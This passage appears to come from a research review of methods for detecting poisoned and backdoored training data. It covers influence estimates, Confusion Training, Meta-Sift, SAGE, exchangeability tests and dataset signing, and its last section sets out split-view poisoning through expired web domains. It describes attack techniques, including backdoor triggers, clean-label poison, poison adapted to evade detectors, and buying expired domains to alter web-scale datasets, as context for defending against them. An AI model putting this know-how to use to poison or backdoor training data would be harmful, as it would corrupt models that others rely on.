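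Estimates for groups have another problem, because adding up the effects of individual examples ignores how they interact. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes adding up more accurate individual estimates, which account for how the loss curves once each example is gone. For instance, if two of the ten training values were poisons equal to 10 and the other eight were 0, removing both poisons would shift the mean by −2. The ordinary estimates add up to −1.6 and the rescaled ones to about −1.78, which is closer but still understates the joint effect.

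In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) report that an example's effect can itself vary with the random choices made in training, so the example may appear critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. They therefore measure influence with a statistical test of whether the effect stands out from this randomness, and report that their method reliably detected poisoned examples in data used to train a language model.

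A ranking can also be informative without identifying the data that caused a behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three influence methods on language models similar to GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by later standards. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model learned it, they checked whether the methods ranked the removed sentences highly.

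The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact being tested, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and the property tested. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a high score can come from another feature that the training and test sentences share. Clean examples that resemble the misclassified input could likewise mislead an investigator looking for poison, so a high influence score is a reason to examine an example but doesn't prove that someone planted it.

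## 2020–2025: Comparing suspect data with clean examples

Influence estimates reduced the computation needed to measure a training example's negative impact, but they still miss backdoors when the trusted inputs don't contain the trigger. From about 2020, researchers increasingly used clean examples to test whether a suspect example differs from clean data in the way that poison does.

This approach can detect backdoors because the suspect data contain the trigger. If 100 training images have a yellow sticker and a false label, comparing them with clean images includes the sticker in the comparison, even if the defender doesn't know to look for it. Rare but genuine photographs also stand out, so a detector needs some further sign of poison.

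### Learning what clean data look like

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, wanted a detector that required no knowledge of the attack or of the model under attack. Their method builds a "mimic model", which should behave like a model trained only on clean data, and rejects examples that don't fit it:

1. Add synthetic examples to the trusted set. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces them with two neural networks, one that makes artificial examples and one that tries to tell them from real ones. A third network checks that each artificial example matches its intended label.
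2. Train a second GAN on the trusted and synthetic examples, and keep the network that judges whether an example is real. This is the mimic model.
3. Use the trusted data to set a minimum score, and flag any suspect example that scores lower.

The first step generates synthetic examples because a defender often has too few trusted examples to train the mimic model directly. The synthetic examples can only reflect the variety in the trusted set, so the trusted set must still be representative.

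Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois on a targeted clean-label attack, one that used a GAN to make poison, one that changed labels, and one on regression. On average, De-Pois scored over 0.9 on both accuracy and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. None of the attacks used a trigger, so these results don't show how well De-Pois detects backdoors.

An attacker who knows about the mimic model can also attack it directly. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq got most of their altered images past it, even when they had to work from an imitation of the defence (*Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, 2022). They measured whether the images got through, but didn't retrain a model on them.

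### Making a model forget ordinary patterns

Many detectors train a model on the suspect data in the usual way and then look for traces of poison in the model. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) object that these traces can be weak and that an attacker can design poison to suppress them. But because the defender controls the training, they can train a model solely to expose poison, even if it is useless for anything else.

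Their method, Confusion Training, does this as follows:

1. Train a model on all the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Draw one batch of suspect examples and one batch of trusted examples, and give each trusted example a random wrong label.
3. Take a training step on both batches, with much more weight on the mislabelled one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, choosing new wrong labels each time.
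5. Flag the suspect examples whose labels the model still predicts.

Suppose an attacker added a small square to photographs of frogs and labelled them "truck". The mislabelled batches contain frogs with labels such as "ship" and "cat", so the model stops associating a frog's ordinary features with any one label. No trusted image contains the square, so the model keeps associating the square with "truck". The final model gets clean frogs wrong but still predicts "truck" for the poisoned ones. A match between prediction and label is therefore a sign of poison, although it normally suggests a good example.

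The wrong labels have to keep changing. A network could memorise fixed ones along with all the suspect data, and step 5 would then flag everything. Leaving out the correct label makes the model do worse than random guessing on clean images, so with ten classes it should match fewer than one in ten of their labels.

Qi and colleagues run several rounds. After each, they drop some of the suspect examples that the model fits worst, so poison makes up a growing share of what remains. They flag examples only in classes that look like the attacker's target. The trusted images don't need labels, since the model from step 1 can label them accurately enough.

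With 2,000 clean images, the method found 94% to 100% of the poisoned images in each test, with false-positive rates of 0% to 3.5%. The tests covered eleven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, every attack's success rate was below 5%.

Reducing the trusted set to 250 images mainly increased false positives. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

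| Trigger | Poison found, 2,000 clean images | False-positive rate | Poison found, 250 clean images | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Second image blended over the picture | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Wave pattern, clean-label | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Slight warping | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.6% | 10.8% |
| Patches, adapted to evade detectors | 96.0% | 2.8% | 84.3% | 17.2% |
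| Blended image, adapted to evade detectors | 96.2% | 3.5% | 92.7% | 21.4% |

A smaller trusted set represents clean data less well, so more ordinary patterns survive the confusion. In the worst case, the defender would discard about 10,700 of the 50,000 training images. Models retrained on the rest were still more than 91% accurate, compared with 93% to 94% without the defence.

The flags are also poor evidence that an attack took place. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method flagged 2.2% of the images when it had 2,000 clean examples and 12.5% when it had 250. If 150 of 50,000 images were poisoned and the method found them all, a false-positive rate of 1% would still mean that only about 23% of the flagged images were poisoned.

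Confusion Training did better on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs. When 1% of the images were poisoned, it found at least 99.5% of them in three attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied collection is harder for the confused model to memorise. On data from 600,000 program files, the method found at least 99.8% of the poison in two attacks on a malware detector and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean samples.

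On CIFAR-10, two network designs gave stable results, while two others, which are harder to train, often failed. The defender can use a different network for the final model. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet with a network of 11 million parameters, then trained one of 150 million on the remaining images, and none of the three attacks worked on the larger network.

### Training in opposite directions

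*ASSET* (2023) also changes the training to separate poison from clean data, but it does so by lowering the loss on the trusted set while raising it on the suspect data. For clean suspect examples, the two effects largely cancel out because those examples resemble the trusted ones. Nothing in the trusted set offsets the increase for poisoned examples, so they should end up with a higher loss.

The earlier example with one parameter θ, nine clean values of 0 and one poisoned value of 10 gives a simplified picture. With a trusted value of 0, the quantity to minimise is:

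trusted loss − average suspect loss = θ²/2 − [0.9 × θ²/2 + 0.1 × (θ − 10)²/2] = θ − 5

The θ² terms cancel, and lowering the remaining expression moves θ away from the poisoned value. As θ falls from 1 to 0, the loss on each clean value drops from 0.5 to 0, while the loss on the poisoned value rises from 40.5 to 50. Training has to stop at some point, or θ will keep falling and fit the clean values badly too.

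*ASSET* covers seven backdoor attacks in ordinary labelled training, four with false labels and three clean-label, and compares its method with other detectors, including Confusion Training. The poison makes up 10% of the data in one attack and 0.05% in another, which would be 25 images in a collection of 50,000.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a competing method, tested ASSET against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. ASSET had an average true-positive rate of 20.25% and a false-positive rate of 34.58%. Flagging 34.58% of the images at random would have found more of the poison on average. The share of poison ASSET detected ranged from 97% in one attack to less than 1% in two others.

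These figures may be a poor measure of how well ASSET works as designed. Yuan and colleagues used a different network from the one in the original work, which they acknowledge may have affected the results, and they gave every detector only ten clean images per class. Still, the test suggests that a defender should try ASSET on data with known poison before relying on it with a new network.

### Comparing gradient directions

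Yuan and colleagues' own method compares activation gradients in a model trained normally on the suspect data. For an image with label y, the activation gradient lists how the model's score for y would change if each part of an inner layer became slightly more active. A backdoored model has to give clean and poisoned images of the target class the same label, so its inner layers may represent them similarly, and a detector that compares those representations can miss the poison. The gradients of these images can still point in different directions.

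The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the activation gradient of every suspect image at each layer.
2. Within each class, measure the angle between each image's gradient and that of a clean reference image.
3. Look for classes whose gradients are unusually spread out, since these probably contain poison.
4. In each such class, find the image whose gradient is furthest from the reference, and score every image by which of the two it resembles more.
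5. Remove images with a low score, recalculate the scores and repeat until they settle.

The score uses the cosine of an angle, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Let c be the cosine between an image's gradient and the clean reference, and f the cosine between it and the furthest image. Then:

closeness to the clean reference = (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − c)]

An image with c = 0.9 and f = −0.8 scores 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. An image with c = −0.7 and f = 0.95 scores 0.05/1.75, or about 0.03. The method removes the second image because its score is below the cut-off of 0.05.

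With ten clean images per class (100 in all), the method found an average of 96.66% of the poison in the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 99.92% in eight attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.14%. Even with one clean image per class, it found over 90% of the poison in many attacks. Its detection rate also stayed high when the clean images came from a different collection with the same ten classes, which is encouraging for defenders whose trusted and suspect data come from different sources.

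Most of these tests poisoned 10% of the training data. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the share to 0.5%, the method still found around 90% of the poisoned examples in most attacks. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned and the method kept its average true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10, about 36% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned.

The method found 90.06% of 5,000 images poisoned with the simplest patch trigger. It missed about 497, far more than the 20 that were enough to create a backdoor in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment. Calculating gradients at every layer may also require a lot of computation for large models. Yuan and colleagues suggest checking only the later layers, where the separation was usually clearest.

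### Poison made to resemble clean data

Attackers have developed backdoors to defeat detectors that compare representations. One technique is to add the trigger to some images but leave their correct labels in place. The trigger then no longer guarantees the attacker's label, so the model relies on it less, and its representations of poisoned and clean images become harder to separate. Qi and colleagues tested Confusion Training and eleven other defences against three attacks of this kind. Each of the other defences failed against at least one attack on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, while Confusion Training, with 2,000 clean images, found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every attack.

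Such comparisons depend heavily on the set-up, as results for an older detector, SCAn, show. SCAn looks for clusters of representations and uses clean data to recognise them. Against two of the three adapted attacks on CIFAR-10, it found none of the poison in Qi and colleagues' tests, but 99% and 100% in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Qi and colleagues tried to use the lowest share of poison that kept each attack effective, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 10%. Other details also differed, but the larger share of poison probably made the clusters easier to find. Comparing detection rates across the two papers therefore can't show whether Confusion Training or activation gradients work better.

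Confusion Training assumes that a model can still learn the backdoor after it has forgotten the ordinary patterns. Qi and colleagues looked for attacks that might break this assumption. In one, the trigger changes each class to the next, so the attacker's label depends on what the picture shows. The method found 86.6% of that poison. In another, the trigger is a rotation of the picture, which adds no foreign pattern, and the method found 83.6%. The attacks succeeded on retrained models only 5.7% and 7.2% of the time, so both largely failed.

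Neither attack came from a search for the best way around the defence, and Qi and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may exist. They also tested only backdoor attacks. A targeted attack without a trigger may contain no shared pattern for the confused model to retain.

### A test based on exchangeability

Confusion Training has no mathematical guarantee. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) set out to provide such a guarantee for their own test, which relies on exchangeability.

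A sequence of examples is exchangeable if every order is equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, but they are not independent, because each card limits which cards can follow. If a new example is exchangeable with n clean examples, it is no more likely than any of them to be the strangest of the group.

The test measures strangeness from a model's output probabilities. It gives each possible label y for an input x a p-value:

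p-value of y = number of the n + 1 examples at least as strange as x with label y / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that the label fits the input badly compared with the other examples. The test then works as follows:

1. Train one model on the clean reference set and another on the suspect set.
2. Calculate the p-value of every label for input x with each model.
3. Keep the smaller of the two p-values for each label.
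4. Flag x if even the largest of these is at or below a threshold ε.

The test therefore flags an input if no label is plausible under both models. For a stop sign with a trigger sticker, the p-values might be:

| Label | Clean reference set | Suspect set | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The largest value in the last column is 0.02, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 flags this input. An ordinary stop sign would pass because "stop" would have a high p-value under both models.

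The theorem states that the test can always detect an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack "effective" if the p-values for an input with the trigger meet two conditions for some number r. The attacker's label has a p-value below r with the clean reference set, and it is the only label with a p-value above r with the poisoned set. No label then has a p-value above r with both sets, so a test with the threshold r flags the input.

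The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, which requires the two sets to give conflicting answers. The theorem still has some value because it holds regardless of how the attacker made the poison or how much computing power they had. It also fits the earlier finding that backdoors look like natural features unless the defender assumes something about the attack. Here, the clean reference set provides the missing information about which features are natural. But the theorem doesn't cover attacks that succeed less decisively, and the formal definition covers changes to existing examples but not the addition of new ones.

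Exchangeability also limits false alarms. If both sets are clean, each rules out the correct label for a new input with probability at most ε. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 2ε, or 10% when the threshold ε is 0.05. Esfandiari and colleagues lower this limit to 9.75% by assuming that the two sets are independent.

In their experiments, the false-positive rate was much lower. They trained one model on a complete clean training set and another on a copy with 1% poison, then tested 500 clean and 500 triggered images that neither model had seen. With a threshold of 0.1, the test missed 1.2% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on GTSRB, with false-positive rates of 1.6% and 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised the miss rate on GTSRB to 14.3%. When neither model had learned a backdoor, the test flagged 9.8% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images because no label fitted them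 well.

Esfandiari and colleagues describe their error rates as competitive with those of Confusion Training, but the two methods were tested on different tasks. Confusion Training used at most 2,000 clean images to find poisoned examples in a training set, while the exchangeability test used a whole clean training set to flag new inputs. A defender with that much clean data could train on it instead. The test could filter inputs to a model in use, since an attacker has to include the trigger to activate the backdoor, but the experiments don't show that it can find the training examples to remove.

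The same limitation applies to their test on Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one unaltered photograph. The test examined that target photograph, not the altered training images. With 1.1% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 35% of 100 trials. At a threshold of 0.15, the test had a false-negative rate of 9% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

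Esfandiari and colleagues do not establish the minimum amount of clean data a defender needs. They ask whether it depends on the model's complexity, and whether some kinds of poison are provably impossible to detect without clean data. The results for Confusion Training and activation gradients with small trusted sets give only rough guidance, because they come from particular attacks and networks.

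## 2022–2026: What happens when the clean subset is contaminated

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the poison themselves, so they knew the trusted set was clean. A real defender can't be sure of that. Zeng and colleagues took five defences that rely on a trusted set, added poisoned examples to the trusted set, and measured how much worse each defence became.

### A few poisoned references

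| Defence | What the score measures | Poison in the trusted set | Score with a clean set | Score with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | Share of poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUC | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
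| Meta-Weight-Net | Accuracy of the trained model | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The frequency-based detector checks an image's frequency spectrum for traces of a trigger. MNTD classifies whole models instead of individual examples. It trains 256 clean and 256 backdoored models on the trusted set and learns to tell them apart. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

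I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both repair a backdoored model by adding a trigger to some trusted images and retraining the model to ignore it. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why a few poisoned images in the trusted set counteract its retraining more easily.

The study's abstract states that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% poison in the trusted set. Only the I-BAU result, at 0.8%, fits that description. The trusted set contained exactly 1% poison for the frequency-based detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for Meta-Weight-Net. Han and colleagues repeat the claim as if it held for all five.

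Meta-Weight-Net, which weights training examples by their loss, coped much better than the others. A fifth of the training labels were also wrong in that test, so the trusted set was no cleaner than the training data. Accuracy was still almost 12 percentage points higher than the 69.99% without a defence. The wrong labels were random, so they probably pulled the model in many directions, whereas backdoor poisons all teach the same association.

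The size of the drop can also vary. In a second test of the frequency-based detector against the same type of attack, Zeng and colleagues drew the 100 trusted images at random from data with 5% poison. The detector found 89.27% of the poison with a clean set and 44.88% with a set drawn this way, which contains five poisoned images on average. In the first test, it found only 3.11% with a single poisoned image in the set. Contamination did serious harm in both tests, but the 3.11% figure is not a reliable measure of the harm one poisoned image does.

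### How likely contamination is

Zeng and colleagues hired inspectors to view each image with its label on a web page and decide whether the image was clean and matched the label. As described earlier, the inspectors missed most clean-label poison. Against the ten attacks that changed both image and label, they missed only 10.8% of the poison on average, but even that may be too much. From 1,000 images with 100 such poisons, they would accept about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, making the accepted set 1.3% poison, which is more than the share that disabled three of the five defences. A random 100 of the accepted images would include at least one poisoned image about 73% of the time.

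These datasets were 10% poison, however. If only 0.1% of the data is poisoned, 100 images drawn at random without inspection have a 90% chance of being entirely clean, but 1,000 images have only a 37% chance. A defender who wants a larger trusted set to cover more of the data's variety is therefore more likely to include some poison.

*BaDExpert* (2023), which proposes a detector for inputs that contain a trigger, suggests taking the clean subset from the test set that developers normally keep to evaluate a model. This saves effort, but test data from the same source as the training data may contain the same poison.

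Automated screening can be worse than choosing at random. Zeng and colleagues tried five methods that score how unusual each example is, and kept the 100 images per class with the lowest scores. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a trained model and gives lower scores to images closer to it. When Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, had poisoned 10% of one class, all 100 images this method chose from that class were poisoned. Narcissus uses a trigger optimized to push models strongly toward predicting the class, which may be why the poisoned images appeared so typical.

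Ranking examples by their influence on their own loss helped Koh and Liang find randomly flipped labels, but it did badly against a more systematic attack that labeled 1,000 pictures of cats as "dog". Only 72% of the images the method selected from the dog class were clean, compared with 83.3% for random selection.

### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean subset by splitting the data in two. A model trained only on clean data should do badly on poison, so the method searches for the part B that makes this quantity as large as possible:

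total loss on the examples outside B, after training on B

B must contain at least half the data. In the earlier example with nine clean values of 0 and one poisoned value of 10, training on the nine zeros gives θ = 0 and a loss of 50 on the value left out. If B leaves out one of the zeros, θ is about 1.11 and the loss is 0.62. The first split gives the larger loss, so the zeros form the clean part.

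The method assumes that most of the data is clean. If six of the ten values in the same example were 10s, the largest loss would come from training on the 10s, and the method would select the poison. The method would also leave out a single 10 that was unusual but genuine, so the selected set may lack rare examples.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights gradually:

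1. Train a model for one pass over all the data, with every example counting equally.
2. Make a second pass in which a small network turns each example's loss into a weight. Adjust the model to fit examples with high weights, and adjust the small network so that the examples with low weights have a high loss.
3. Repeat both passes with different random choices to get five pairs of networks.
4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur every image at random for each pair, and average the weights that the five pairs give it.
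5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

The small network works like the one in Meta-Weight-Net but needs no clean data. Step 4 relies on earlier findings that a model's response to a clean image changes little when the image is slightly distorted.

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under each of twelve attacks. None of the selected images was poisoned in any of three runs, and the same was true on traffic signs, faces and three parts of ImageNet. But in eight of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, only the 100 images selected from the target class could have been poisoned, so three runs tested about 300 selections for each of these attacks. A method that picked a poisoned image 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of picking none in 300 selections.

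When I-BAU used the images Meta-Sift selected as its trusted set, it reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 10.65%, compared with 12.58% when it used clean images chosen at random. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Meta-Sift picks images with especially consistent features, which make hidden triggers easier to reconstruct.

Much of the method's ability to select clean images comes from averaging over distorted copies. With 5% patch poison on CIFAR-10, five pairs of networks could select up to 5,170 images without including any poison, while one pair could select 1,550. Without distortion, the limit was 280. On the traffic signs, the limit was about 4,000 images against one label-changing attack and about 2,000, or 5% of the data, against Narcissus. That is enough for most defences that require a trusted set, but too few to train a good model on directly.

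### Attacks designed to get past Meta-Sift

The simplest way to defeat Meta-Sift is to poison half the data, though few attackers could control that much of a large dataset. When 40% of the data was poisoned, the images Meta-Sift selected were still clean, but at 50% they contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as a random selection.

Zeng and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of the method and access to all the data. In one attack, they added noise to each poisoned image until a model trained on clean data fitted it well, which cut the average loss on the poisoned images from 5.135 to 0.0015. In another, they chose the noise so that five trained pairs of networks gave the poisoned images high weights and would have selected only poisoned images from the target class. But the defender trains new pairs on the altered data, and these again selected 1,000 clean images in every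 test.

Some of these tests are weak evidence because the noise ruined the attack it was supposed to hide. Narcissus normally succeeded 100% of the time, but only 5.78% or 9.81% of the time with the added noise. The patch attack is better evidence, since it still succeeded about 90% of the time and Meta-Sift still excluded its images. Neither type of noise accounted for how the defender's new networks would respond to the altered data, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could do so.

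### Later tests of selecting clean data

Meta-Sift did less well when other researchers tested it in a different setting. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considered users who train only the last few layers of an existing image model because they lack the computing power to train the rest. Meta-Sift missed poison even from simple backdoors, particularly in noisy photographs of house numbers. Confusion Training, the method that makes a model forget ordinary patterns, found none of the poison from two standard attacks despite having 1,000 clean images. With so few layers to train, the model couldn't forget ordinary patterns well enough for the poison to stand out.

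Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defender should look for a few examples that are very likely to be clean instead of trying to find all the poisoned ones. Their method keeps an image only if it belongs to the largest cluster of its class in every network layer examined, and gives priority to images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. It selects 1% of each class.

The method then expands the set with a version of Confusion Training that adds the images the confused model fits worst. In this setting, the images with the highest losses were all clean, while those with the lowest losses included both clean and poisoned ones. The initial 1% contained no poison in 212 of 225 tests, covering nine attacks on each of five datasets, with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned. When the set grew to half the data, poison made up less than 1% of it in most tests, but as much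 as 3.3% in one. Like Meta-Sift, the method requires clean images to outnumber poisoned ones within a class.

A defender with a clean subset still doesn't know which of the remaining examples are poisoned. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that using Meta-Sift to identify poison requires knowing what share of the data is poisoned or guessing a threshold. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift this way and removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from CIFAR-10, they caught at most 105 of 500 poisons on average. Meta-Sift wasn't designed for this, but *Q-Detection* (2025) still called it the state of the art for filtering poisoned data, while listing the amount of computation it needs as a drawback.

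Another option is to use a separate model to choose the clean subset. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) does this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It then passes the subset to defences that normally need about 5% of the training data to be clean. The defender then has to trust CLIP, whose training data is too large to check by hand.

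### Using verified poisons as well

Han and colleagues argue that a thorough inspection will confirm some examples as poisoned, and that discarding them wastes information. Confirmed poisons show what the particular attack looks like, which a clean reference of normal data cannot show. Their method, SAGE, uses 22 verified CIFAR-10 images by default: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

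SAGE compares images by feature vectors from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker hasn't poisoned. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between suspect image i and verified image j, and let gⱼ be 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The suspect image's score is a weighted average:

score of i = sum of exp(τ × sᵢⱼ) × gⱼ / sum of exp(τ × sᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over the verified images, and τ sets how strongly the most similar ones dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. It doesn't fit any parameters to the 22 images, which are far too few to train a classifier.

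Suppose a suspect image is equally similar to both verified poisons, and less similar, by the same amount, to each of the 20 clean images. Because there are ten times as many clean images as poisons, the image reaches a score of 0.5 only if this gap in similarity is at least ln(10)/τ. With τ = 13, one of the values in the paper, the minimum gap is about 0.18.

The method worked well against three clean-label targeted attacks, each tested at three strengths with 500 poisoned images. On average it found at least 480 of the 500 in every case and removed less than 2% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. After these removals, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

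Models trained from scratch reached about 90% accuracy after cleaning, compared with about 95% without a defence. The removed images probably don't explain this drop, because accuracy fell just as far with the Deep k-NN defence, which removed only about 200 to 240 images.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, though this was enough to reduce successful attacks from six in 20 to two. It was also less effective against clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success rates. In the three "Wicked" attacks, the attacker poisons the images that are best at teaching the backdoor:

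| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.8% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% |

An attacker whose trigger works 27% to 46% of the time can try again with another image, so these backdoors remain a threat. The results for Confusion Training are also far worse than in Qi and colleagues' tests. One defence, FLARE, cut the success rate of the Wicked attacks to about 10% or less, but left the model only 46% to 55% accurate.

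### Balance and mistakes in the verified set

The clean examples need to cover every class. If a defender draws 20 at random from ten equally common classes, any given class has a 12% chance of being left out. Clean images from that class then have no close clean reference, and their nearest match may be a verified poison. This probably explains why SAGE discarded so many more clean images with random selection, as described earlier. With random selection, SAGE also needed about five verified poisons instead of two to find a similar number of the remaining poisons. Even with balanced references, SAGE may discard more than the 180 to 220 clean images reported for that comparison, since the totals from the main tests imply between 270 and 505.

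Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image is wrongly verified as clean. In the simple case above, one mistake would raise the required difference in similarity from 0.18 to about 0.23. With two mistakes, the suspect image would be as similar to two supposedly clean images as to the two known poisons, so its score could never reach 0.5 and SAGE would keep every poison of that kind. Mistakes are less likely because a defender has only 20 clean images to check, but two could be enough to disable the method.

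Mistakenly flagging clean inputs may matter less than letting poisoned ones into the clean subset. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a defence that uses inputs flagged by a detector to find the direction in which a trigger shifts a model's internal representation. The defence usually worked nearly as well when 10% or 20% of the flagged inputs were clean. This would be expected if it compares the average flagged input with the average clean one, because mixing in 20% of typical clean inputs makes the difference between the averages a fifth smaller but doesn't change its direction.

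### Where verified poisons come from

Han and colleagues expect verified poisons to come from forensic work, incident response, and inspection by experts or crowds. In their CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned, so an expert who never made a mistake would have to check about 200 random images to find two. At 0.01%, the expert would have to check about 20,000.

Ordinary inspection would be much worse. At the rates Zeng and colleagues measured for clean-label poison, inspectors would have to look at about 1,430 images to catch two poisoned ones when 1% are poisoned, and they would also flag about 130 clean images. The defender would still need a way to tell which two of the flagged images were poisoned.

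After a successful attack, the defender can start from the misclassified input instead. The averaging method in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* could then supply a few reliable examples, which SAGE could use to look for the poisons the averaging method missed. Han and colleagues didn't try this combination.

Before an incident, a defender could use poisons from earlier attacks or create new ones, much as MNTD trains its own backdoored models. But SAGE assumes that the verified poisons resemble the ones still hidden in the data, and examples from another attack may not. Han and colleagues warn that even a single attacker could break this assumption by making the poisons more varied, though this would weaken each one. They leave testing such attacks to future work.

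## 2023–2026: Using dates, signatures and archives to establish which data are clean

Human inspectors miss most clean-label poison, and automatic selection of clean data can also fail. A defender can instead choose a trusted set using records of when data appeared or who published them. These records can be sound even when nobody can see the poison, but they don't prove that the data are clean.

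### What each record proves

Two of the records below rely on cryptography. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key signed exactly that file.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
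|---|---|---|
| Claimed date, such as the creation date stored in a photograph | Only that someone entered this date | Whoever controls the file can backdate it |
| First-seen date, which a collector notes on finding an item | The item existed by then | A copy downloaded later may differ |
| Hash published at a known time | Exactly this file existed by then | Who made the file, and why |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this file | When they signed it, and whether they checked it |

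None of these records shows that the content was clean at the time. An image that an attacker poisoned in 2019 still matches its 2019 hash. To get a trusted set from them, a defender must also assume either that no attack had begun by the recorded date or that the publisher keeps out all poisoned data.

### Signing datasets and models

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, adapted a Microsoft system for authenticating news photographs and videos to machine learning. They complained that people copied training data widely but rarely protected them with more than a hash on a website, made with an old function called MD5. Their system, VAMP, works like this:

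1. The creator of a dataset calculates hashes of the data and labels, lists them in a file called a manifest, and signs it.
2. VAMP stores the manifest and can also write it, or its hash, to a public ledger designed so that nobody can alter earlier entries.
3. Before training, a developer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest.
4. The developer signs a manifest for the finished model, with pointers to the manifests of the data and software that went into it.

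A signature's date normally comes from the signer's computer, and a dishonest signer can set its clock to any date. A trusted outside service can stamp the time instead, but the signer has to arrange for it. The ledger makes up for this weakness by preserving the order in which manifests arrived, so a later manifest can't pass for an earlier one.

If a dataset turns out to contain poison, its users can follow the pointers to every model trained on it. VAMP also hashes large datasets in pieces, which lets a developer keep checking the data during training.

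Unlike the detectors in earlier sections, a hash check doesn't depend on the poison having a measurable effect, so it would catch one altered image among a million. But it only catches changes made after the creator signed, and a creator who unknowingly collects poisoned images will sign them too. Stokes and colleagues describe VAMP as a defence against one class of poisoning, and they assume that the service, the ledger and the signing keys are secure.

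### Web pages that change after indexing

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, contains five billion addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them could raise copyright and privacy problems.

The list stays the same, but the content at the addresses can change. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this cheaply. Owners of websites let their domain names expire all the time, and anyone can buy an expired name and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user of the list see different content. Some of their measurements:

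| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

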